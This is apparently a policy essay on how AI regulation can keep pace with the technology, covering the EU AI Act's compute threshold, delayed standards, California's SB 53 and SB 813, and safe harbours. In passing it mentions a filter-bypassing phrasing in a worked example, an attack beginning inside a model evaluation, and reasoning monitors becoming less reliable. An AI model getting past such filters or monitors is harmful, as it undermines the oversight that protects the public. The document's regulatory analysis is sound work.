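Small differences in the table mean little, because some periods start with a draft and others with a formal request. But the standard took five times as long as the statute, even though people usually expect standards to be the flexible part of a legal system.

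The Digital Omnibus shows that legislators can amend a statute quickly when they have to. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. According to the European Union's final text, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties it postponed were due to begin. Without such a deadline, EU legislation usually takes much longer. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication.

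### The EU's unrevised threshold

The legislators who set the EU's threshold at 10^25 FLOP expected it to go out of date, so they let the Commission change it by delegated act. A delegated act lets the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

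The power comes with a duty. The text of Article 51(3), in the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has known for some time that many people consider a change necessary:

- **July 2025.** The Commission planned to brief national governments on an update at a meeting on 18 September, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision.
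- **February 2026.** The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, in an internal note that MLex had seen. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises the note.
- **April 2026.** The Commission still hadn't committed to an update, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.
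- **July 2026.** The Omnibus amended many parts of the AI Act but left the threshold alone. The Commission had preferred to keep the two subjects separate.
- **August 2026.** The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, with the threshold still at 10^25.

In late November 2026, the Commission's page on Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, in a text that included amendments up to 27 July. A delegated act adopted after that date would normally have had to wait at least three months for objections before taking effect. National governments' representatives met again on 18 November, but the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) doesn't mention the threshold. The Commission may have an unpublished draft, but three years after negotiators agreed on the number, there is no public sign that it has adopted a new one.

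The procedure can't explain most of this delay. Even with the longest objection period, the Commission could have changed the threshold several times since the Act entered into force in August 2024. It has left the threshold unchanged for longer than legislators took to propose and pass the Omnibus.

### Why is a simple number hard to change?

Revision is difficult partly because people can agree that the threshold is outdated and still disagree about whether it is too low or too high. Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify a change. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

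With the growth rates used earlier, the two corrections lead to very different numbers after three years:

- To keep pace with the largest training runs, the threshold should rise to 10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.
- To keep covering models with the same capability, it should fall to 10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it may update the Act's compute threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". But a large increase would free many developers from their duties just as the Commission begins to enforce them. The Commission would then have to find dangerous models below the new threshold and designate them one by one.

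Article 51(3) also sets no deadline. LexisNexis notes that the Commission can choose when to adopt such measures if the law doesn't specify a time. Legislators have been stricter about timing elsewhere in the same Act. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on overlaps between the AI Act and product safety laws. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year, according to its Q&A page.

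A legal deadline may not be enough to get a rule written on time. In a 2012 law on biocides, EU legislators ordered the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. The deadline gave Sweden grounds to sue, but the Commission still had to settle a scientific and commercial dispute before it could choose the criteria.

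Officials can reply that the Act doesn't depend on the threshold to keep up. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended its ability to do so by pointing out that its duties apply throughout a model's life and that the Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The Commission was then reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures.

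Her defence is fairly strong for models above the threshold, because the open-ended duties in Article 55 can become more demanding without an amendment. It is weaker for models below the threshold, whose providers have those duties only if the Commission designates the model.

### Duties that waited for standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, were meant to avoid this kind of problem. Legislators wrote fairly general requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and left the detail to technical standards. Once the EU recognises a standard as "harmonised", a company that follows it gets the safe harbour described earlier.

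In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards, according to *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

By then legislators had postponed the duties. Those for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and credit moved 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved 12 months, to 2 August 2028. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the legislators blamed late standards and guidance, and member states' delays in setting up their authorities. They wrote that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

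General wording alone had therefore not kept the rules usable. Companies knew, for example, that their systems had to be accurate enough, but not what evidence an inspector would accept. They could have devised their own methods, as companies are expected to do under a goal-based duty, but the legislators decided that most needed more help. Unlike the duties for frontier developers, the high-risk rules cover thousands of businesses, many of them small.

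The duties for developers of general-purpose models started on time in August 2025, although no harmonised standard existed for them either. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested one, and it pointed developers to the Code of Practice instead. The Code gives them less legal protection than a standard would, but it was ready three weeks before the duties began. An open-ended duty can take effect without a standard if the regulator is willing to rely on a provisional document.

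The Commission first proposed a more flexible postponement. Once it confirmed that enough standards and other aids were available, a transition period would have begun, and the high-risk duties would have started when that period ended. If the aids never became available, the duties would have started anyway on the two dates now in the law. Legislators kept those dates and dropped the earlier trigger, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

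Their choice made planning easier. Under the Commission's version, a company wouldn't have known whether its duties began in early 2027 or at the end of the year. Companies also help to write technical standards, so some would have had a reason to work slowly. The disadvantage is that the duties will not start earlier if the standards are finished ahead of time.

### Guidance is quick, but limited

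The Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets the AI Act, and it can change them much faster than the law. In 2025 it proposed 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model counts as "general-purpose", as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports. Within a few months it had raised this tenfold, to 10^23, in the final guidelines published on 18 July, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

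The Commission can revise a number through guidance if the Act itself doesn't contain it. Guidance can explain how to count training computation towards the 10^25 threshold, but it can't replace that figure, because legislators wrote it into the Act. Drafters who want officials to be able to revise a number quickly therefore have to keep it out of the statute. Even then, a court can reject the Commission's interpretation.

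Guidance can also be late. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, partly because it wanted more time to make them legally certain, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Officials have reason to prepare guidance almost as carefully as law, because companies rely on it almost as much.

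### California reviews, an agency acts

Unlike Article 51(3), California's SB 53 sets a deadline for reviewing its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider how simple the definitions are, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that a company meets the definitions.

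The department has a deadline but can only make recommendations. If it recommended a new threshold in January 2027, the legislature would have to pass a bill, which would normally take effect in January 2028, though two thirds of the legislators could make it take effect immediately. The Commission can change its threshold itself but has no deadline for doing so.

An agency can act quickly if it has the power to make a rule and a strong reason to do so. For example, chemists kept slightly altering fentanyl, a powerful opioid, so that each new version was not on the list of banned drugs. On 29 December 2017 the US Drug Enforcement Administration announced that it would ban the whole class of related substances, and it did so on 6 February 2018.

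The agency could move this fast because Congress had given it an emergency power for imminent dangers to public safety. It had to give 30 days' notice but could skip the usual process of collecting and answering public comments. American export officials can similarly bypass the usual procedure, but they still took about 11 months to close the gap that Nvidia had used with its A800 chip. They had to find out how well the slower chip worked for AI and then choose limits that would be harder to design around.

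A regulator of frontier AI would need that kind of investigation too. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an agency could suspend the test in a day. Replacing it takes longer, because somebody has to build a new test, check it and decide which score should trigger the duty. Legal power to act quickly removes only the delay that procedure adds, not the time needed for this work.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

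Legislators could avoid repeated amendments by writing a rule that adjusts itself. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least 10 per cent of the computation used for the largest training run so far. Suppose the largest run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as with Grok 4, and grows fivefold a year, and that a hypothetical Model M took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The last column assumes the threefold yearly gain in efficiency used earlier.

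| Year | Largest run | Threshold | Is Model M covered? | Computation a new model needs to match M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes | 1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | No | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 6.25 × 10^27 | No | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The law stops covering Model M in the second year, although the model's weights haven't changed. If it could help a novice make a biological weapon at the start, it still can, and better tools may have made it more useful. Yet its developer could stop assessing it and remove expensive safeguards.

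The law could continue to cover every model it has once covered, but that would help only with Model M itself. New models as capable as M would fall outside the law by the end of the first year. By the end of the third, a newcomer could build one with less than one five-hundredth of the threshold, and the law would never cover it.

A relative threshold works well if the law exists only to study new dangers at the cutting edge, because it keeps the list of covered models short without anyone having to amend the law. It is a poor way to control a known danger, which needs a threshold that stays at the same level of capability.

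A moving threshold also makes one company's duties depend on another's training run. If a developer trained a model with ten times as much computation as the previous record, the threshold would rise tenfold and some of its rivals would immediately be free of their duties. Developers planning a model couldn't predict whether the law would cover it, and they might not know how much computation the record holder had used. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing a fixed threshold every January.

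Another option is to write the threshold's growth rate into the law. Everybody could then calculate the threshold years ahead, but it would depend on a forecast. Suppose the threshold starts at 10 per cent of the largest training run and rises fivefold a year, while the largest run only doubles each year. After three years, the threshold would be 12.5 times the size of the original largest run (0.1 × 5^3), but the new largest run would be only 8 times that size (2^3), so the law would no longer cover any model.

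### Rules that expire, and lists that change

An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless officials renew it, so they have to justify keeping it. Without one, an outdated requirement stays in force until they change it.

How long a rule should last depends on what it contains. ARI's blueprint would let its whole federal law lapse after nine years, which may suit a law that creates an agency and assigns powers. A rule that names a benchmark would need to expire much sooner. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, so a rule that named it with a two-year expiry would have required a discredited test for the last six months.

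The main danger of an expiry date is that a useful rule can lapse because legislators are deadlocked. They may also renew a rule routinely without examining it. The American ban on fentanyl-related substances was temporary and would have ended in 2020. Congress extended it repeatedly, sometimes for only a few months, and made it permanent in July 2025. The expiry date kept the subject on the agenda, but people working with these substances spent five years not knowing how long the rule would last.

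Drafters can make expiry safer by specifying what applies afterward. When a named test expires, the law could require the developer to choose its own test and justify it to the regulator until officials name a new one. A broader duty would then replace the detailed rule, so its expiry would not leave a gap.

A law can also refer to a list that an expert institute keeps. For example, in November 2021 the American cyber security agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to repair every software flaw in a catalogue it maintains. The deadline for newly discovered flaws is normally two weeks. CISA can add a flaw as soon as it has evidence that attackers are using it. These additions, sometimes several a week, change what agencies must repair without any change to the order itself.

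This works well partly because each addition is small and the remedy is usually clear. But adding a test of biological capability to a list could cost every developer millions of dollars or delay a release, and specialists might disagree about whether the test measures anything useful. The institute's choices would then matter about as much as legislation. Parliament could limit that power by fixing the purpose of the list, requiring the institute to publish its reasons and allowing appeals, though each would slow the institute down.

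### What does speed cost?

Fast procedures save time mostly by leaving out consultation and analysis. Before proposing the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission consulted on broader digital policy in spring 2025 and then held a four-week call for evidence, which drew 513 responses. It did no formal impact assessment, and argued in its proposal that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. Yet the final law postponed protections for job applicants and borrowers by 16 months, and legislators could have chosen a shorter delay.

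Consultation can also correct mistakes. A developer that had used 5 × 10^22 FLOP would have been above the threshold for a general-purpose model in the first draft of the Commission's guidelines, but was below it in the final version, which appeared 15 days before the duties began. Skipping the consultation would have saved a few months, but it would have given that developer duties that the Commission later decided it shouldn't have. Even so, the developer may have spent money preparing for those duties before the final version appeared.

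Rules made without the usual steps depend more on trust in the agency. Congress barred ordinary court challenges to the temporary drug bans, although the Supreme Court held in 1991 that a defendant could still challenge one in a criminal trial. Scientists complained that the fentanyl order made it harder to study related compounds that might have medical uses. An agency with a similar power over AI could stop a dangerous model within weeks, but it could also use that power against a company the government disliked.

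Courts can also undo a revision after companies have adapted to it. In 2019 the Commission used a delegated act to classify some powders of the white pigment titanium dioxide as suspected carcinogens. Manufacturers sued, and the General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because of errors in the scientific assessment. The EU's highest court confirmed the annulment in August 2025, almost six years after the Commission acted. A rushed change to an AI threshold would give developers similar grounds for a lawsuit if officials couldn't show how they chose the number.

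Frequent revisions also make a rule less predictable. Regulators usually compensate by giving companies time to prepare, but the notice period uses up part of the rule's useful life. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months. If a regulator had adopted the test on the day OpenAI recommended it and given developers six months' notice, the test would have lost its main supporter before anyone had to use it.

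A regulator could shorten the notice period by requiring developers to run a new test immediately while delaying any penalty for a bad score. Developers would get time to adjust, and officials would learn whether the test worked before penalties depended on it. Until the penalties took effect, a developer could legally release a model that the new test had shown to be dangerous, unless a broader duty also applied.

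## Which requirements should be fixed and which left open?

Lawmakers can choose between a detailed rule and a broad duty for each requirement in a statute, and they can back up a detailed rule with a broad duty. Schuett and colleagues have set out a method for choosing requirement by requirement.

### How specific, and who decides?

The first step is to find the most specific wording that would still be useful. Lawmakers can be very specific when experts understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. They have more reason to be specific when companies badly need certainty or would read a looser duty in their own favour. These considerations can conflict. For instance, a developer may want certainty about biological testing when nobody yet knows which test to require. A precise rule would provide that certainty but might require the wrong test.

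Lawmakers next decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details. Schuett and colleagues would consider who has the necessary knowledge, how often the details will need updating, whose interests fit the law's purpose, and whether the legislature or regulator can supervise whoever gets the job. A standards body can sometimes draw on more expertise than a regulator, but if AI companies dominate it, the regulator may be the better choice.

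Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government published before its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the details |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safety measures to a model's capabilities | Rather abstract | Developers, while regulators oversee their policies |
| Model evaluations and simulated attacks | Rather abstract, even in voluntary standards | Developers |
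| Reporting and sharing information | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including for model weights | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Relatively specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Regulators for software flaws, standards bodies and companies for flaws in models |
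| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific, but more abstract for new problems such as AI agents | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on the risks of AI | Relatively abstract, though rules on access for outside researchers could say more | Government institutes for priorities, researchers and companies for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for objectives, developers for techniques |
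| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | Mostly developers, though standards bodies could recommend practices |

Schuett and colleagues call their framework a coarse tool and say they are unsure exactly where many of the practices belong. Still, the three practices they would specify in the most detail mainly produce information, such as incident reports and labels. They would keep requirements abstract for practices that directly prevent harm, except for security.

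### What has changed since 2024?

Schuett and colleagues advised against naming a particular evaluation because the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies from one model to the next, and a developer's own staff know most about how to do it. The advice looks even better now that several well-known benchmarks have stopped being informative within months.

But the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside an evaluation, and none of the nine practices deals specifically with containing a model during testing. Lawmakers could write a fairly specific rule for this, such as a ban on running cyber attack tests on machines that can reach the internet, while leaving the choice of test open.

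Their advice on capability policies now looks too loose. They suggested that legislation could be at least as specific as the commitments 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Since then, OpenAI and its critics have disagreed about what OpenAI's own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause. A regulator still can't easily say which capability should trigger which safeguard. But it could require each company to name in its policy who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and to settle doubtful wording before a release.

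Legislation on identifiers, by contrast, has been less specific. The EU adopted an open duty to mark AI-generated content and left the techniques to codes of practice. This is consistent with the framework, which expects standards to be more specific than statutes, but "rather specific" may describe only the lowest level of the law.

### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues would make most requirements more specific over time. They would start with broad duties under close supervision, plus the few specific rules that are ready, and add more rules as best practices emerge and regulators become more capable. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.

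The 2025 paper *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommends much the same for Britain. It calls for principles that don't prescribe how companies meet them, and a regulator free to adapt its rules so they don't "ossify".

British finance shows what can happen when a regulator imposes broad duties without supervising firms closely. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) cites the legal scholar Julia Black on the rise of principles-based financial regulation and its retreat after the financial crisis. In 2008 the regulator's own auditors found that it had supervised Northern Rock too loosely before the bank failed in 2007. The regulator's chief executive said in 2009 that a principles-based approach doesn't work with people who have no principles.

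An official taking this approach could reasonably treat a practice as settled if several competing developers use it, it has kept working through at least two generations of models, and an inspector can check it. Requiring two people to approve access to model weights would probably qualify already. Monitoring a model's written reasoning would not, because OpenAI found it less reliable for GPT-6 Astra than for the previous model.

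### What if practice never settles?

Developers may change their methods so often that specific rules never become practical. Broad duties that were meant to be temporary would then be permanent, and the public would keep depending on a regulator able to judge novel arguments. That is a serious weakness, because a government can more easily fund an expert agency for three years than for thirty.

Some requirements can be settled sooner than others. Medical researchers have had to register clinical trials in advance for about two decades, while the drugs in those trials have changed constantly. Similarly, a rule that AI developers must register each safety trial and report every result could outlast dozens of specific tests.

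ARI also worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that a federal regulator couldn't set and check its standards fast enough. Its blueprint would require developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their research, and to report any major change within four business days. The statute would define broad categories and leave the exact measurements to regulators, such as the share of computation that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI-produced work that a person examines. These reports would show the regulator when its next review may come too late, though they wouldn't make a safeguard last longer.

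### Do open duties let the leading developers write the rules?

The opposite objection is that practice will settle too readily on methods that suit the first companies to develop them. Under a broad duty, the leading developers would choose their own methods for several years. Officials would then treat those methods as best practice and turn them into rules that newcomers with different approaches would have to follow. Schuett and colleagues warn regulators about this kind of industry capture.

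Writing detailed rules immediately wouldn't remove developers' influence, because a legislature that knows little about evaluations has to consult experts, most of whom work for the developers. But companies lobby over a bill for some months before legislators vote on it in public, while they can shape "best practice" for years through technical decisions that hardly anyone notices.

ARI would let developers contribute to the standards but not write them. The regulator would also use government analysis and independent research, and could require more than the industry usually does. California has chosen a weaker version of this approach for selecting AI auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* requires a state agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose rules that favour one company, but won't necessarily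 object if the rules benefit them all.

### Five tests

The framework's questions cover knowledge and incentives well, but they give less attention to how companies avoid rules and to mistakes that nobody can undo. The cases of chips, passwords, benchmarks and leaking houses suggest five tests for any proposed requirement:

1. Is the link between the required means and safety stable? If it is, lawmakers can fix the means.
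2. Can somebody check the outcome before serious harm occurs? If so, lawmakers can fix the outcome and leave the means open.
3. How easily can a developer stay outside the rule? If a small redesign is enough, the rule needs a broader duty behind it.
4. How able is the regulator? Officials who can't judge a technical argument need rules they can check by counting or looking.
5. How bad would a wrong answer be? If a mistake is irreversible, the law should require the developer to stop when in doubt.

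The table applies these tests to five requirements. The last is a hypothetical ban on one kind of deployment. It would prohibit any AI system from ordering synthetic DNA unless a person approves the order.

| Requirement | Stable link? | Outcome checkable in advance? | Easy to avoid? | Skill needed to enforce it | Cost of a wrong answer | Best form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes | Not needed, since the report is the aim | Fairly, by calling an incident minor | Low | A late or needless report | Fixed rule |
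| Compute threshold | Weakening | No | Fairly, by distilling a larger model or using more inference | Low | A dangerous model that nobody examines | Fixed number, plus a power to designate other models |
| Named biological-risk test | No | No | Yes, through the choice of settings or trials | Low to read the score, high to choose the test | A dangerous model on the market | A code that officials can revise quickly |
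| Security of model weights | Partly | Partly, through simulated theft | Less so if inspectors visit | High | Weights that nobody can get back | Fixed minimum plus a broad duty |
| Ban on unapproved DNA orders by AI | Fairly | Yes, at the supplier | Yes, if people approve every order | Low | A pathogen, or delays to useful research | Fixed rule with published exceptions |

For incident reporting, the exact deadline matters less than having one. The EU's Code of Practice sets a deadline of two days for some incidents and five for others, according to the law firm BCLP. California requires notice within 24 hours when the danger is imminent, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation* (2026). The definition of "incident" needs more thought, because a company can avoid the rule by defining the word narrowly.

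A compute threshold does badly on the first test, but lawmakers should still write one into law, because it only has to trigger an examination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making such a regime harder to avoid by selling the latest AI chips only to developers that take part.

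The biological test is the hardest case, because a weak regulator has the most reason to want a named test and is the least likely to notice when it stops working. Other people can also add to a model after the developer has tested it. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. A legislature that put a test in the statute would be assuming that nobody could do something similar for biology. If no regulator is able to choose and replace the tests, lawmakers can only create one or restrict release until one exists, because better wording won't solve the problem.

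Security requirements should be partly fixed and partly open. Under the EU's Code, a developer defines a "security goal" and chooses measures to meet it, including blocking unauthorised access to its network and guarding against its own staff (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). This lets the measures change as attackers improve. But the developer would bear only part of the harm from a theft, with the rest falling on its customers and neighbours, so it may set its goal too low. Requiring a few fixed measures, such as two-person approval, sets a minimum level of security.

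The DNA rule could also go out of date, even though it looks simple. If laboratories come to make most of their own DNA with desktop machines, an inspector at the supplier will no longer see most of the DNA they use. The drafters could avoid this by covering DNA that laboratories make as well as DNA they order.

### One regime that combines the forms

Since different requirements need different forms, a complete law will probably contain several. Suppose a legislature passes one with four parts (the details are invented):

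- A numerical trigger. The law covers any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any other model that the regulator designates.
- A general safety duty. A developer may not release a model, or use it internally, until it has shown in a safety case that the risk is below a level the legislature has set.
- Fixed minimum measures. The developer must register every safety trial and report every result, isolate tests of cyber attacks from the internet, require two people to approve access to the weights, and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
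- A revisable code. The regulator publishes a list of recommended tests and safeguards. A developer that follows the list is presumed to meet the general duty, unless it has good reason to think that a recommended measure doesn't work.

Britain regulates the security of telephone networks in a similar way. According to the UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice*, regulations from 2022 set out specific security measures, and a code explains technical steps for carrying them out, with expectations that vary by company tier.

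Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, training will take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is above the trigger, so the developer notifies the regulator in January, before training starts. The duty to notify doesn't depend on whether the model will be dangerous, which nobody knows yet.

In June the developer tests the finished model. The code recommends Test V, run with a search tool, and accepts a score below 40 per cent as evidence that a model needs no special safeguards against biological misuse. The model scores 34 per cent. But when testers connect it to specialist biology software in another trial, it can help with 13 of the 20 tasks involved in making a weapon. Specialists consider help with 12 tasks to be material.

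The developer registered both trials, so it has to report both. Because it now has good reason to doubt that Test V is enough, it can no longer rely on the presumption and has to satisfy the general duty directly. It gives only vetted users access to the biology software, adds a filter from the code's list, and explains in its safety case why these measures are sufficient. The regulator accepts the argument in August, and the developer releases the model.

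In October a researcher finds a phrasing that gets past the filter half the time. The developer reports this within 72 hours, and the regulator suspends the filter from the list the same day. Every developer that relied on the filter loses the presumption and must restrict access or prove safety another way. The regulator lists a better filter in December.

If the law had contained only the code, the developer could have released the model in June with a score of 34 and no safeguards. The general duty was useful here because a fixed rule about registration supplied the evidence. Without that rule, the developer could have left the biology trial out of its safety case, and the regulator might never have heard of it.

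### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A developer that has carried out the fixed measures may feel it has done its share, especially if inspectors rarely ask for more. Inspectors may focus on the fixed measures because they are much easier to check.

Suppose an official needs 50 hours to check one model's minimum measures and 1,500 hours to review its safety case properly. If developers release 15 models a year, checking the minimum measures takes 750 hours. An agency with ten reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year then has 15,250 hours left, enough to review ten of the 15 safety cases. With half the staff, it could review only four. It could still check the minimum measures for all 15 models and truthfully report that it had inspected every one.

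The legislature can reduce this danger by giving the two jobs to different people with separate budgets. ARI also distinguishes the job of checking whether a developer follows its framework from the job of judging whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might eventually help with the first, but ARI would always leave the second to the government.

Raising the minimum from time to time also helps. In ARI's blueprint, a developer that demonstrates a stronger safeguard can prompt the regulator to require more of every developer in the next cycle. This may encourage a developer to demonstrate a cheap safeguard, since its competitors will have to copy it. But a developer that finds an effective and expensive safeguard has a reason not to reveal it, because using it once could make it permanently compulsory. The government could address this by paying independent researchers to show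 which safeguards are feasible.

### When the safe harbour brings back the old rule

A strong safe harbour can undo the advantage of a broad duty. If following the code guarantees compliance, sensible companies will follow it, and the broad duty will affect only the few that don't. A test named in the code then applies to nearly every release, even though legislators deliberately left it out of the statute.

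A strong safe harbour may also discourage a developer from looking for problems. In the June example, the developer would have had no legal reason to try the biology software, and some reason not to. Even the exception for developers with good reason to doubt the code could discourage testing, because a company can avoid finding such a reason by not running the extra trial. The regulator would therefore need to run some trials itself.

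According to the law firm Pillsbury, a 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless they had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. The act that the governor signed in September 2026 gives developers much less protection. An audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm, and developers don't have to have one. The agency has until January 2028 to set its criteria for auditors, and must then review them regularly.

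The European arrangement falls between the two versions of SB 813, and experts describe it differently. CSET wrote that the Code of Practice offers a "presumption of conformity", but the AI Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. ITPro reported that Google and OpenAI agreed to the Code, while Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code went far beyond the Act. Meta's complaint suggests that a voluntary code can feel like a binding rule to the companies it is meant to help.

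Officials can keep a code more current by reviewing it often. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU will review its Code at least every two years. Suppose a code names a new test that stays informative for 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. If officials reviewed the code every 24 months, developers would rely on the test for 10 months after it stopped being informative. Reviews every six months would shorten that to four months, because officials would replace the test after 18 months.

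Regular review doesn't happen by itself, though. The British telecoms code came with a promise of periodic updates. The UK government's June 2026 response, *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022*, concluded that some sections of the four-year-old code needed updating. Giving each recommended test an expiry date, and keeping the general duty in force after the test expires, would be more reliable than a promise of updates.

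Lawmakers can also limit what the safe harbour covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes no position on whether to shield developers from liability, but warns that any shield must be scoped very carefully. It finds the case strongest where a user knowingly misuses a model and even the best practices couldn't plausibly have prevented it. A shield limited to such cases would protect a careful developer from liability for a determined criminal's actions, but not for dangers the developer could have removed.

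ARI rejects safe harbours altogether. A compromise would be to protect a developer that follows the code from the regulator's fines, but not from lawsuits by people its model harms. The developer could then plan a release around a published list, but would still have to worry if it knew that a test on the list had stopped working.
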